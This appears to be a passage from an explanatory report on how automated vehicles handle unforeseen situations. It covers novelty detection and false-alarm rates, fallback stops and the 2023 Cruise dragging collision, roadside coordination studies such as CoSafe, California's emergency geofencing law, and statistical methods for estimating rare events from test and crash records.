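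Detectors that judge whole scenes have done much worse. *Asleep at the Wheel* (2026) tested a novelty score on 83 driving clips, 20 of which were targets. The score's average precision was 29%, compared with 24% for guessing. Three of its ten highest-ranked clips were targets, and random choice would have found two or three. A detector trained on labelled examples reached 50%, but no labelled examples exist for situations that are truly new.

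*Zero-Label Driving Scenario Complexity Detection via Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture* (2026) used a similar score to find complex scenes, such as unprotected turns, and reached 51%, against 44% for guessing. A network with random weights reached 49%, so the training added only 2 percentage points.

A car must also keep track of an unknown object after detecting it. In *WayPOP*, Mohan, Luz and colleagues (2026) inserted about 670 different computer-generated objects into recordings from Waymo cars, with each object appearing consistently in five cameras as the car drove past. Although the objects never moved, current methods had substantial trouble locating them and recognising them as the same objects over time and across cameras.

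### Why most alarms are false

Suppose one scene in 10,000 is new, and a detector catches 95% of the new scenes and raises a false alarm in 1% of the ordinary ones. In a million scenes, 100 are new and the detector catches 95 of them. It also raises 9,999 false alarms in the other 999,900 scenes. Only 95 of its 10,094 alarms, or about 1%, are correct.

False alarms matter a lot if each one goes to a person. The invented fleet in the blackout example has 800 cars and helpers who can answer 20 requests a minute. Suppose each car meets a new scene every ten seconds.

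| False alarms in ordinary scenes | Share of alarms that are right | Alarms a minute from 800 cars |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 48 |
| 0.1% | 9% | 5 |
| 0.01% | 49% | 1 |
| 0.001% | 90% | 0.5 |

On an ordinary day, a fleet with a 1% false-alarm rate would send its helpers more requests than they could handle. At 0.1%, they could keep up, but more than nine in ten alarms would still be false, and people who see that many false alarms may start to approve requests without looking closely.

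Published detectors are often far from these rates. *ALOOD* (2026) uses a standard measure of how many unknown objects a detector accepts as familiar when it is set to accept 95% of familiar objects. At that setting, the detector flags the other 5% of familiar objects, so a street scene with 20 familiar objects would produce one false alarm on average, even if the detector never missed an unknown object.

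*Gating Before Commitment* (2026) measured false triggers from a system that anticipates conflicts with other road users. In just under six minutes of ordinary city driving, an early version produced nine false triggers and a revised version produced two, or about one every three minutes. Two events are too few to give a precise rate, but if each trigger went to a person, 800 cars at that rate would send about 270 requests a minute.

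Requiring a second detector to agree helps if it makes different mistakes from the first. If their errors were independent, the two together would catch 90% of new scenes with a false-alarm rate of 0.01%, and almost half their alarms would be right. Taking a second image a tenth of a second later helps much less, because a reflection that causes an error in the first image will probably cause the same error in the second.

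The share of alarms that are correct also depends on how common unfamiliar scenes are. If a blackout makes one scene in ten unfamiliar, 91% of the alarms from the first detector in the table are correct. But the fleet then sends about 500 alarms a minute, so the helpers can answer only a small fraction of them.

A car should therefore respond to most alarms by itself, in a way that does little harm if the alarm is false. At a false alarm rate of 1%, each car has three to four false alarms an hour. If it slows down and loses five seconds each time, it loses about 18 seconds an hour, which passengers would hardly notice. It could ask for human help only when an alarm persists and its next move depends on what the object is.

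### Coming to a stop

When slowing down is not enough, an automated vehicle is supposed to reach a minimal risk condition. SAE's standard J3016 defines this as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash. Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that the risk doesn't have to be minimal, despite the name, and that safety is outside the standard's stated scope.

The vehicle gets there by a minimal risk manoeuvre. According to *Automated vehicles* (2026), the international standard ISO 23793 so far covers stopping straight ahead and stopping within the lane, and a part on stopping at the road shoulder is still in development. The robotaxi company Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, chose among manoeuvres by how much of the car still worked:

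| What has failed | What the car does |
|---|---|
| A fault puts its ability to drive at risk | Pulls over to a safe place at the side of the road |
| Part of the main driving system | Slows gradually and steers out of high-risk areas such as junctions |
| The whole main driving system | Stops quickly in its lane |

A car needs good perception and a correct map to pull over, but it relies on them very little to brake in its lane. Braking in the lane therefore depends less on the car's own systems and more on the drivers behind, who have to notice the stationary car and find a way around it.

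*When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) collects cases in which this second assumption failed. About ten robotaxis stopped together in the narrow streets of San Francisco's North Beach in 2023. Several pulled over during severe weather in Austin, Texas, in 2024 and partly blocked traffic, including on a ramp. Another stopped near the scene of a fatal shooting in Austin in 2026 and obstructed an ambulance. The cases come from news reports and public hearings, so they don't show how often such failures happen. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) argues that a manoeuvre carried out without analysing the surroundings shouldn't be called a minimal risk manoeuvre.

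Smith has campaigned for years to add a minimum requirement to the definition in J3016, so that not every stop would count. He bases his argument on the standard's levels of automation. A level 4 system has to deal with its own failures, whereas a level 3 system may rely on a person to take over. If a robotaxi waiting for remote assistance pauses in an active lane in a way that a human driver would not, Smith says, level 3 is arguably the right classification. A company that wanted to call its cars level 4 would then have to make them handle such situations better.

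A floor would be hard to apply to a car whose main driving system has failed completely, because such a car may only be able to stop where it is. The standard would have to either exempt these cars or require a backup system that can steer them out of the way. A floor could also lead designers to make cars leave the lane too readily, and moving after an incident can be much worse than blocking traffic.

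### The Cruise collision

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a pedestrian in San Francisco was crossing a street against the signal when a human driver in a Nissan hit her and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi in the next lane. The engineering consultancy Exponent investigated for Cruise, and Cruise (2024) included a redacted version of the technical report in a filing with the California Public Utilities Commission. The times here count from the robotaxi's impact with the pedestrian:

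| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 s | The Nissan hits the pedestrian at about 22 mph |
| −0.78 s | She lands in the robotaxi's lane, 21.5 feet (6.6 metres) ahead |
| −0.25 s | The robotaxi's software sends steering and braking commands |
| 0 s | The robotaxi hits her at 18.6 mph, and its left front wheel then runs over her |
| 1.78 s | The robotaxi stops |
| 1.83 s | It sets off again to pull over, with the pedestrian underneath |
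| 5.8 s | A mismatch in wheel rotation triggers a new stop |
| 8.8 s | It comes to rest after dragging her about 20 feet |

She survived with severe injuries, according to *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024).

Cruise's software had different responses for different collisions. An emergency stop would have kept the car where it was, but the software classified the collision as a side impact, so it chose the less severe response of stopping in the outermost lane. To locate an impact, it used its tracking data from just before the collision. At that moment, the laser sensors supplying this data could detect only the pedestrian's raised leg, which was bent towards the neighbouring lane.

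The car was already in the outermost lane, so it should not have needed to move. But the edge of that lane was mislabeled on the car's map, and the software did not accept the spot as a stopping place.

The fallback therefore depended on a correct estimate of the impact's location, a correct map, and nobody being under the car. None of these conditions held. A camera on the left side showed the pedestrian's legs throughout, and the software briefly detected them but never classified or tracked them. Exponent found no contributing hardware or software fault, so better maintenance would not have helped.

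After a collision, Cruise's software treated every object that was not a vehicle as a person, so its trouble classifying the pedestrian did not affect its response. The designers had no comparable precaution for uncertainty about where the person was.

The car eventually stopped because a check detected that one rear wheel had turned differently from the others. The check didn't require the software to identify what had happened. Koopman notes that without it, the car might have continued for up to 100 feet.

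Koopman argues that the car should have waited for remote assistance. Staff connected to it within five seconds of the impact, but by then it was already moving. He suspects that public criticism of robotaxis for blocking traffic may have influenced the decision to make cars clear the lane quickly. Exponent concluded that an alert human driver would have realised there had been an impact and investigated before driving on. According to NHTSA, Cruise recalled 950 vehicles in November 2023 because their software might make them pull over after a collision when they should stay still.

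The earlier part of the collision is also relevant to groups. The robotaxi had predicted paths for the Nissan and the pedestrian that were consistent with the two colliding. But its software checked only whether either path conflicted with its own plan, so it did not prepare for a person to be thrown from the next lane. Exponent calculated that a command to brake 0.78 seconds before impact would have avoided contact, although a human driver would probably not have reacted in time. Koopman objects to such comparisons because companies promote their cars' fast reactions as a safety advantage, so they can't use human reaction times to excuse a car's late response.

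### General reactions to the unexpected

Instead of writing a fallback for every situation, designers can give a vehicle broad reactions. Marron and colleagues propose a list that goes well beyond slowing down when confused. Some of the reactions also make a vehicle easier for others to predict, and some do the opposite:

| Reaction | Example | Effect on predictability for others |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down when confused | A car reduces speed on a highway; a factory vehicle stops | Usually better, unless the braking is sudden |
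| Probe | A factory vehicle nudges a large object to find out if it is an empty box | Worse during the probing |
| Copy others | A car joins a line of queued cars instead of using an empty lane | Better, if the others are right |
| Ask for help | A car contacts a control centre or a person nearby | Little change, since nobody knows how long it will wait |
| Announce intentions | A car indicates from far away that it will stop at a crosswalk | Better |

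Slowing down narrows the range of places where a car could be. The car in the earlier example, driving at 10 m/s, could be anywhere in a stretch of almost 20 metres after two seconds. At 5 m/s the stretch is about 14 metres. But drivers behind don't expect a car to brake for no visible reason. Companies reported 115 collisions of vehicles in automated mode in California from 2014 to 2019. Of these, 68 were rear-end collisions, and sudden or overcautious braking probably explains some of them.

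Some of the Japanese drivers who fled the tsunami probably hadn't seen the wave and turned around because other drivers did. Copying worked for them, but it is riskier among identical robotaxis, because a car that follows another through a gap in the cones repeats the first car's mistake.

Marron and colleagues also want a system to monitor its own history, unlike a fly that keeps hitting the same window. This would help the four cars that repeatedly creep into the junction and stop, because a car that detected its fifth identical failure could try something different, such as waiting for a random time. They also recommend making it easy for people to help a vehicle that hasn't detected that it needs help, for instance by letting a passer-by warn it of danger.

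That last idea fits the Cruise collision better than slowing down when the software is uncertain. The software definitely but wrongly classified the collision as a side impact and acted on that, so a rule triggered by uncertainty would not have helped.

### Breaking the least important rule

Sometimes a vehicle recognises a situation correctly but finds that every option breaks a rule. In 2019, Andrea Censi and colleagues proposed rulebooks for such cases. Like the ranked contracts of Phan-Minh and colleagues, a rulebook ranks a vehicle's rules and uses lower-ranked ones only to break ties. It also scores how badly a planned path violates each rule, whereas the contracts check only whether a property holds.

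Suppose a tree has fallen across a car's lane on a two-lane road with a solid line in the middle. The designers have ranked four rules:

1. Do not hit anything (score: speed of impact).
2. Do not force oncoming traffic to brake (score: seconds missing from a safe gap).
3. Do not block the road (score: seconds standing still, after the first 30).
4. Do not cross a solid line (score: metres driven across it).

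| Option | Rule 1 | Rule 2 | Rule 3 | Rule 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive on | 10 m/s | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pass now, close to an oncoming car | 0 | 2 s | 0 | 25 m |
| Wait ten minutes for a road crew | 0 | 0 | 570 s | 0 |
| Wait 20 seconds for a gap, pass, return late | 0 | 0 | 0 | 60 m |
| Wait 20 seconds for a gap, pass, return promptly | 0 | 0 | 0 | 25 m |

Rule 1 excludes driving on, rule 2 excludes passing now, and rule 3 excludes waiting for the crew. The car therefore waits for a gap and, following rule 4, takes the shorter crossing to minimise its time on the wrong side of the road.

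If the designers had ranked rule 4 above rule 3, the car would wait ten minutes behind the tree. The 30-second allowance matters just as much. Without it, the car would cross a solid line to avoid standing still for one second behind a taxi, because no violation of a lower rule can outweigh a violation of a higher one.

Rulebooks may leave some rules unranked, so a regulator can set the most important priorities and manufacturers can add their own. Two cars could then comply with the same official rulebook but behave differently at the same tree, and the drivers around them couldn't tell in advance which one would wait.

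The method also depends on the perception software recognizing obstacles. If the software labels the tree as "road", as the laser model did with the armchair, driving on appears to break no rules, so the method chooses it. A power cable tangled in the branches would be equally dangerous if the software had no category for it.

### Driving models that reason in language

A system that reasons about a scene in words might infer that a cable in a fallen tree could be live, even if no engineer wrote a rule about it. Several recent driving models produce such reasoning along with a planned path. NVIDIA reported in 2025 that its model Alpamayo-R1 planned up to 12% more accurately in difficult cases than a version that produced only paths.

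*Patronus* (2026) describes a system, built on the later model Alpamayo 1.5, that is meant to use language reasoning only when a scene requires it. In the version described, even the lowest alert level triggers the reasoning, and the novelty score measures changes in the scene rather than whether something is out of place, like a mattress on a highway. The system also receives perfect perception data and has no benchmark results yet. It is therefore evidence of what designers want to build, not of how well such a system handles unusual scenes.

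An engineer can use a model's written reasoning to predict its behaviour only if the reasoning matches what the model does. A model might write that it will slow down for a ladder and still plan the same path as on an empty road. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) includes a test that could reveal such a mismatch. The researchers edited one dangerous object into the front camera image of each of 66 real driving scenes. An automated judge then compares the model's output and planned path with and without the object. The researchers refined the judge's instructions using separate scenes that people had rated.

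Reasoning also takes time. The best method of Ünal and colleagues needed instructions of more than 24,000 tokens (word fragments) for each photograph. A car driving at 10 m/s keeps moving during such an analysis, so a faster system has to keep it safe until the analysis is finished.

### More capable or easier to predict?

Tandon and colleagues recommend that, in addition to stopping, automated vehicles learn to recognise people in authority, interpret gestures and spoken instructions, and accept remote guidance from people. Such vehicles would get stuck less often and leave fewer problems for police and ambulance crews to solve.

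Vassev and Hinchey, in *Adaptation to the Unforeseen*, are more cautious. They propose that designers set a range within which a system may adapt, and that the system should not go beyond it without human control if doing so could weaken a property such as safety. They argue that engineers can't use model checking, which systematically examines all the states of a mathematical model, on behaviour that nobody foresaw, and can only simulate random conditions and test what happens.

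A car that stops whenever something is wrong follows a simple rule that other road users can learn, but they may not expect it to stop where it does. A driver behind a robotaxi at the fallen tree would expect it to go around, as a person would. Tandon and colleagues describe a draft standard, IEEE P3474, that would measure whether people find an automated vehicle's behaviour understandable and predictable. By that measure, a more capable car that goes around the tree can be more predictable than one that stops.

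This works best where people agree on what to do. Where they don't, a car with more options is harder to predict. Marron and colleagues suggest that vehicles negotiate, as drivers do when someone is in the wrong lane, but nobody can know the result until they finish. A new version of a driving model may also behave differently from the old one, so what other drivers have learned about a company's cars can suddenly become wrong.

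Designers can reduce the conflict by fixing a few limits and leaving the car free within them. At the fallen tree, for example, the car could choose when to go by any method, including language reasoning, as long as it never drives faster than 3 m/s on the wrong side and always keeps a checked emergency plan. Braking at 8 m/s², it could stop within about 60 centimetres once the brakes engage, and an oncoming driver could rely on that without knowing how the car makes its decisions.

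However, the limit also makes the car take longer to pass the tree. Covering the 25 metres takes 2.5 seconds at 10 m/s but more than 8 seconds at 3 m/s. An oncoming car at 14 m/s travels 35 metres in the first case and about 117 metres in the second. On a winding road, the slower car may never have a clear view that far ahead, and it would then have to wait behind the tree for help.

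## Can an outside coordinator settle conflicts between vehicles?

If two cars stop on opposite sides of a fallen tree, each may wait for the other to pass first. Nobody is in danger, but the road stays blocked. A coordinator that can observe both cars could end the wait by sending one through.

*CoSafe*, a November 2026 paper from Fudan University in Shanghai, uses a roadside unit, a computer with sensors and a radio, to settle conflicts between vehicles. It starts from the case where two cars' separate safety monitors prevent a crash at a junction but leave each car waiting for the other. The researchers simulated each of three driving systems with no safety layer, with an earlier layer called ARGUS that takes over each car separately, and with the roadside unit.

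| Safety layer | Collisions | Deadlocks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 296 | 14 |
| Separate takeovers (ARGUS) | 61 | 40 |
| Joint plan from the roadside unit | 20 | 8 |

ARGUS prevented about four in five collisions but almost tripled the number of deadlocks. A better monitor in each car might not fix this, because the right action for one car depends on what the other car's monitor does. The cars deadlock if both yield and crash if both go.

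### How the roadside unit makes a joint plan

Each participating car sends the unit its position, heading, speed, planned path, and next target point and manoeuvre. It also sends a compressed bird's-eye view of what its sensors detect. The unit merges these views with its own and adds a detailed map and the state of the traffic signals. It then projects all road users' movements three seconds ahead, using the reported plans for participating cars and predictions for everyone else.

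The unit checks each participating car for four hazards:

- **Collision:** the car's outline, enlarged by a safety margin, will overlap another road user's.
- **Stop signal:** the car will enter the zone of a red light or stop sign without slowing to 0.1 m/s or less.
- **Deadlock:** the car has stood still for some time with no stop signal to explain it, and it is part of a wait-for cycle.
- **Stalling:** the car has stood still in the same way but is not waiting for anyone.

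When a car stops, its projected path shrinks to the spot where it stands and no longer crosses any other car's path. To check for deadlock, the unit therefore uses the path the car was planning just before it stopped.

For each car with a hazard, the unit starts from a library of typical movements, such as driving straight on, turning and changing lanes. It adapts them to the scene and discards any that would take the car off the road or into a road user that the unit cannot or need not redirect. It then searches for the best combination of non-conflicting paths, one per car. Good paths stay close to the car's intended route and away from other traffic. Braking is the last resort, and if no other combination works, all the cars with hazards brake.

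Suppose the southern car would reach the point where their paths cross in 1.5 seconds and the eastern car in 2 seconds. The unit gives the southern car priority because it would arrive first. It stores this decision so that the order does not change a moment later, and rejects any combination in which the eastern car goes first. Both cars then follow the paths they receive. A third car without a hazard keeps its own plan, and the unit plans around it.

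### What the simulations measured

The full test used seven driving systems on 46 simulated routes, each with two to eight automated cars among other vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists. The roadside unit reduced violations from 492 to 60, a drop of 87.80%. Two systems, UniAD and VAD, caused 303 of the 492 violations, but the reduction is still 82% without them.

The driving score, which combines the share of the route completed with penalties for violations, rose by 70.03%. This is the average of seven percentage changes, and the weakest systems raise it. VAD's score rose by about 165%, while the score of CoLMDriver, whose cars already negotiate with one another, rose by 14%. The average score rose from 56 to 86 out of 100, an increase of 54%.

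Collisions fell by 92% but deadlocks by only 68%. With VAD, collisions fell from 133 to six, while deadlocks rose from one to five. *CoSafe* explains that some cars were already too close together for any forward path to work. The unit cannot tell a car to reverse, so it stopped them all, which often turned an imminent collision into a deadlock.

The researchers also removed or replaced parts of the system, using a driving system called TCP:

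| Version | Collisions | Deadlocks |
|---|---|---|
| No roadside unit | 21 | 4 |
| Complete roadside unit | 2 | 1 |
| No information from the cars | 14 | 5 |
| No checks for deadlock or stalling | 2 | 9 |
| Best path for each car, chosen separately | 82 | 1 |
| Fixed order of priority | 18 | 2 |
| Random pauses | 26 | 8 |

The version with 82 collisions had the same view of the junction and the same hazard checks as the complete one, but it picked each car's path without considering the paths it was giving to the others. It did far worse than having no coordinator at all. This suggests that a coordinator has to choose the paths together as well as see the whole scene. Random pauses also did badly, although a random draw can free cars that are stuck at a junction. These cars were often still moving, and a pause at the wrong moment can leave one in another's path.

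In another test, cars with three different driving systems shared routes, as cars from several companies will on real roads. Violations fell from 79 to 17, although the unit had no information about which software each car used.

The unit took about 80 milliseconds on average to compute an intervention, less than half the time the fastest driving system took to plan. This excludes radio delays. In separate tests, the researchers delayed or dropped the unit's messages to the cars, but not those from the cars to the unit. With a half-second delay, in which a car at 10 m/s travels 5 metres, TCP had six collisions instead of two. With 30% of the messages lost, it had three.

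The hazard checks also made mistakes. About one intervention in six was unnecessary, and the unit failed to intervene before about 6% of violations.

### Giving each car its own piece of road

*Correct by Design Coordination of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Bozga and Sifakis, 2022) describes a central program, the Runtime, that gives every vehicle a stretch of free space along its route. The vehicle may choose its own speed but must always be able to stop within that space. At the end of each cycle, the vehicle reports its new position and speed, and the Runtime calculates new free spaces.

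Suppose a car drives at 10 m/s and has 30 metres of free space. By the paper's illustrative figures, it can brake at 3.4 m/s², accelerate at 2.5 m/s² and change its acceleration once a second. It needs 10² / (2 × 3.4) = 14.7 metres to stop.

- If it accelerates for the next second, it will travel 11.25 metres and then need 23 metres to stop. The total of about 34 metres is too much.
- If it holds its speed, it will travel 10 metres and then need 14.7 metres to stop. The total of 24.7 metres fits.

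The car therefore holds its speed, which leaves it 20 metres. If the Runtime adds nothing, the car has to brake in the next second, and it stops within the space it has left.

The safety proof goes one cycle at a time, like the researchers' later proof for cars that calculate their own free space, but here the Runtime has a contract too. As long as the cars stay within their spaces and can stop there, the Runtime guarantees that it will never take back space a car still has and that no two free spaces will overlap.

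At a stop sign, a car's free space ends at the line until its turn comes. Bozga and Sifakis prove that the cars' free spaces never overlap under their rules for following, stop signs, merging and speed limits. They leave traffic lights out of the proof because covering them would require further assumptions about how the lights work and how crossing vehicles behave.

The safety proof does not rule out deadlock. In the paper's example, cars fill a roundabout so that none can reach an exit, while other cars wait to enter. To prevent this, the Runtime has to limit how many cars enter a loop of roads. If a loop has four junctions joined by four 30-metre stretches of road, and each waiting car needs 7 metres, one car can block each junction and four can fill each stretch. Then 4 + 4 × 4 = 20 cars can lock the whole loop, so the Runtime must stop the twentieth from entering.

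The researchers prove that, with such limits, the cars never all stay stopped. This is a weak guarantee of progress because one car could still wait forever while others keep passing.

### Comparing the proof with the measurements

The proof holds for any number of vehicles and for every situation that satisfies its assumptions. No set of simulations could establish this. But the proof assumes that every vehicle takes part and that the Runtime has correct positions for all of them. The paper's simulations are small demonstrations, with 5 and 18 vehicles.

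*CoSafe* tested its unit among road users who don't follow its instructions, and 60 violations remained. Its design works step by step, like the proof, with each joint plan meant to lead from one safe scene to the next. This requires accurate perception and predictions, and cars that follow their paths closely. Neural networks supply the perception and predictions, and nobody has proved bounds on their errors.

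The two designs also differ in what a car does when it receives no message. Suppose the roadside unit sends "go" to the southern car and "yield" to the eastern car, but only the first message arrives. The eastern car then follows its own plan, which the unit has just classified as unsafe. Under the Runtime, a car needs new permission to go beyond its free space, so if a message is lost, the car stops at the end of that space. Bozga and Sifakis do not model lost messages, but the cars should stay apart as long as the Runtime keeps that car's space reserved.

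The drawback of the safer default is that if the Runtime lost contact with a whole city, every car there would soon stop where its permission ended, much as Waymo's cars stood waiting for remote assistance at junctions where the traffic lights were out. Cars under the roadside unit would keep driving and would commit as many violations as they did before the unit was installed.

### Situations outside the coordinator's rules

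A coordinator's specification can be incomplete in the same ways as a car's. Suppose firefighters have laid a hose across the road and a robotaxi is about to drive over it. The car won't hit another road user or pass a stop signal, and it is moving, so none of the four checks detects a problem. Engineers can add checks, and *CoSafe* suggests one for cars that enter restricted lanes. But the coordinator must be able to calculate any new check quickly from its data, and a new path must be able to solve the problem, which it can't if a car's brakes are broken.

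A check can also report a hazard that isn't there. Under the paper's definition of stalling, only a red light, stop sign or similar signal is a good reason to stand still. If a police officer at the roadside holds a car back on a green light and the junction is briefly empty, the car counts as stalling. The unit could then send the car a path through the junction, against the officer's instruction. It could likewise order a car to drive on when the car has rightly stayed put after hitting a pedestrian, as the Cruise robotaxi should have done. Overriding only unsafe cars is a good limit on the coordinator's power, but it works only if "unsafe" is defined correctly.

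Shared perception makes errors rarer, but each remaining error can affect several cars. In the test with TCP, information from the cars reduced collisions from 14 to two, probably because several viewpoints reveal things that one sensor cannot detect. However, if the merged view is missing a cyclist, the unit may route several cars through the cyclist's position. Cars with different perception software may disagree more than the simulated cars did, because the researchers gave every simulated car the same program for producing its bird's-eye view.

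A power cut can disable the coordinator just when the cars need it. Unless the roadside unit has backup power, it shuts down along with the junction's traffic lights.

The roadside unit plans around cars that don't take part and never tells them to yield. If one of them is on a collision course with a participating car, only the participating car can receive a new path. Drivers or companies that value speed might therefore prefer to stay out. The simulations do not show how well the unit works as participation falls, because all the automated cars whose driving was scored took part. Under the Runtime, a single human driver who ignores the free spaces violates an assumption of the proof.

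### Emergency geofencing in California

California law already provides for an outside coordinator. Assembly Bill 1777, passed in 2024, lets emergency officials tell a company to keep its driverless cars out of an area, a measure called emergency geofencing. Companies have had to comply since 1 July 2026. This is close to what SAE calls prescriptive cooperation, except that the official instructs the company and the company instructs the cars.

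Under section 38751 of the Vehicle Code, as published on FindLaw, dispatchers, police officers and first responders can issue such a message. The message can identify the area by an address, a junction, coordinates or any other customary means, and it must include an initial duration, which officials can extend. The company then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area.

The two-minute deadline applies only to the company's instruction, so a company can meet it while its cars are still stuck inside the avoidance area. California Insider's report that the cars have two minutes to leave overstates the law. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that commenters objected to requirements in the draft rules that went beyond the statute, and that the department reworded its definition of an avoidance area to match the statute. The DMV still expects the cars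 to leave, and may restrict or suspend a company's permit if they don't.

Three days after the duty took effect, traffic jammed in San Francisco following the Fourth of July fireworks. Alvarez (2026) reports that more than a dozen Waymo cars appeared to be disabled, and that several had run out of battery and needed towing. Cars in that condition could not have obeyed a command to leave. Geofencing also doesn't set the order in which cars leave. If all the cars in an area take the shortest way out, they may block one another, so a coordinator like the roadside unit would still have a role in setting that order.

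Officials have since put more pressure on companies to clear the way:

- In July, NHTSA told robotaxi companies to stop their cars from blocking first responders and wanted changes by the end of the month, according to KFBK News Radio's *NHTSA Sends Warning To Robotaxi Companies* (2026). Entrepreneur quotes a federal regulator's letter from that month, which rejects the idea that emergency scenes are rare "edge cases".
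- Later that month, Representative Kevin Mullin announced a federal bill that would require better communication with first responders during emergencies such as power cuts, as The Voice (2026) reports.
- In October, Moon (2026), in *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*, reported a new state rule with penalties for obstructions of more than 30 minutes.

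The October rule requires cars to actually get out of the way, which a geofencing instruction doesn't guarantee. The 40-minute ambulance delay that SFCTA reported from the blackout would have exceeded the rule's half-hour limit. But half an hour is a long time for an ambulance to wait, so cars still need to move well before the penalty applies.

### Who may give orders?

An emergency agency may not be able to start using geofencing on the day it needs it. The agency first notifies a company that it wants to send geofencing messages, and the company has 30 business days, or about six weeks, to provide the necessary information. This is probably why a California State Assembly (2024) press release called the system "opt-in". An agency that hasn't signed up before an earthquake may have to use the telephone instead.

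The company also has to check that a message is genuine. A fake one could clear robotaxis out of a neighbourhood or send them into streets that firefighters need. California DMV's *Order to Adopt* requires companies to certify that their vehicles meet industry standards for defending against false control commands. The statute does not specify how a company should verify the sender of a geofencing message, and any check has to fit within the two minutes. The agency and the company could agree on a method during the weeks of preparation.

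Genuine orders can conflict too. Suppose a fire dispatcher closes a street to robotaxis for an hour, and a police officer at the corner, who hasn't heard about it, waves one into that street. Section 38751 entitles both to give orders but doesn't rank them. A roadside unit could add a third instruction by sending the car a path straight ahead. As with the two aircraft over Überlingen, each order might be safe if everyone followed the same one.

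The law requires companies to answer officials' calls within 30 seconds, and the remote operator must be able to immobilise a car or move it as an official directs. The officer at the corner could therefore settle the matter for one car with a short call. But if the dispatcher's order has put 50 cars in the same position, the company needs enough operators to take the calls, and they all need to apply the same ranking.

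## How much uncertainty is left after testing?

A company can rehearse only events that somebody has imagined, such as a fire dispatcher's order that conflicts with a police officer's wave. It can still use its records to estimate how often events nobody has imagined might happen, as long as the records contain enough independent observations.

### A clean record

Suppose a test car has driven n miles without hitting a cyclist. If the chance of hitting one is p per mile and the miles are independent, the chance of a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−pn). This falls to 5% when pn is about 3. So if p were above 3/n, the car would have had more than a 95% chance of hitting a cyclist. Statisticians conclude with 95% confidence that p is below 3/n, and call this the rule of three.

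California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires most companies to drive at least 50,000 test miles before they apply to offer a public service. By the rule of three, driving that far without a given type of event shows only that its rate is below about one per 17,000 miles. By Waymo's figures, human drivers in its cities have a crash with a serious injury about once in 4.8 million miles, so an average human driver would have a 99% chance of covering 50,000 miles without one. To show by the same rule that its cars do better than that driver, a company would need more than 14 million miles with no such crash. The state's minimum can expose a very bad system but can't establish that a system is good, which is one reason the state also asks for other evidence.

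The rule assumes that future miles will resemble past ones. Strictly speaking, engineers therefore have to restart the count after a software update that changes how the car drives, unless they can argue that the old miles still apply.

### Situations of a new kind

The rule of three applies only to a named event, such as hitting a cyclist. In 1953 the statistician I. J. Good published a method for events that have no name yet, and credited it to his wartime colleague Alan Turing. The method divides the number of kinds of situation that have occurred exactly once by the total number of observations. The result is roughly the chance that the next observation will be of a new kind.

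Suppose a fleet's engineers sort 1,000 requests for remote help by what caused them:

| How often a kind has occurred | Number of kinds | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| More than ten times | 12 | 850 |
| Two to ten times | 30 | 110 |
| Once | 40 | 40 |

The Good–Turing estimate is 40/1,000, so about one request in 25 will be of a new kind. To see why, we can take one request out of the log at random and compare it with the other 999. Its kind is missing from those 999 only if it occurs once in the log, and the chance of drawing such a request is 40 in 1,000.

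The estimate depends on how finely the engineers sort situations into kinds. If they treat closed ramps and closed lanes as different kinds, more kinds will appear only once in the log and the estimate will rise. The estimate also doesn't measure danger, since many new situations are harmless. And it holds only for the conditions in which the fleet collected the log. Waymo notes that its current cities have no appreciable snowfall, so its records from them can't be used to estimate how many new situations a first snowy winter would bring.

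### Many rare surprises

The safety engineer Philip Koopman argued in 2018 that fixing each surprise as it appears may barely improve a system, because the surprises may have a heavy tail. In a heavy tail, each kind of surprise is extremely rare, but there are so many kinds that surprises remain frequent.

Imagine two cars that each meet a dangerous surprise once per million miles. Their engineers test them for 100 million miles and permanently fix every kind of surprise the first time it occurs.

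| | Ten kinds of surprise | 100,000 kinds of surprise |
|---|---|---|
| How often each kind occurs | Once in 10 million miles | Once in 100 billion miles |
| Kinds found and fixed | Almost certainly all ten | About 100 |
| Surprises left afterwards | About one in 22 billion miles | Still about one in a million miles |

The second team has done ten times as many repairs and made the car 0.1% better. Engineers can use Good's method to distinguish the two cases early. If they logged the surprises without fixing any, the first car's log would soon fill with repeats, while almost every entry in the second car's log would be unique.

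Nobody knows exactly how heavy the tail is on real roads, but it is easy to find events that might belong to it. Koopman and Fratrik (2019) list things a car may have to predict, including protected wildlife, attempted carjackings, chairs put out to reserve parking spaces, and the "Pittsburgh left", in which the first driver at a red light turns left as soon as it goes green. Their list also includes people who supervise several vehicles at once.

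The argument is weaker if one repair, such as a general rule to brake for solid objects, covers many kinds of surprise. If each repair in the second case also removed a random 1% of the remaining kinds, surprises would become about half as frequent over the same 100 million miles. That is a much larger reduction than 0.1%, but still far from the first team's result.

### Waymo's crash record

Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. The company compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas:

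| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| With any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| With an airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| With a serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

Waymo counts its own crashes from the reports it must file with NHTSA, whoever was at fault, and human crashes from police records. It weights the human figures by where its cars drive, because dense districts have more crashes. It also raises the human injury figure, since NHTSA estimates that police are not told of 32% of injury crashes. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%. The airbag figures are not corrected this way and still show a reduction of 82%, so the overall result doesn't depend on the correction.

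Injury crashes between vehicles at junctions fell by 96%, but rear-end injury crashes fell by only 48% and now make up almost half of the total.

Outside researchers have done a similar analysis on fewer miles. For *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, IIHS, an American safety institute funded by insurers, judged for itself which reported crashes were serious enough for a police report. It counted 64 such crashes involving Waymo's driverless cars in about 50 million miles, or 1.3 per million. It could not calculate rates for other companies because it had no mileage figures for them.

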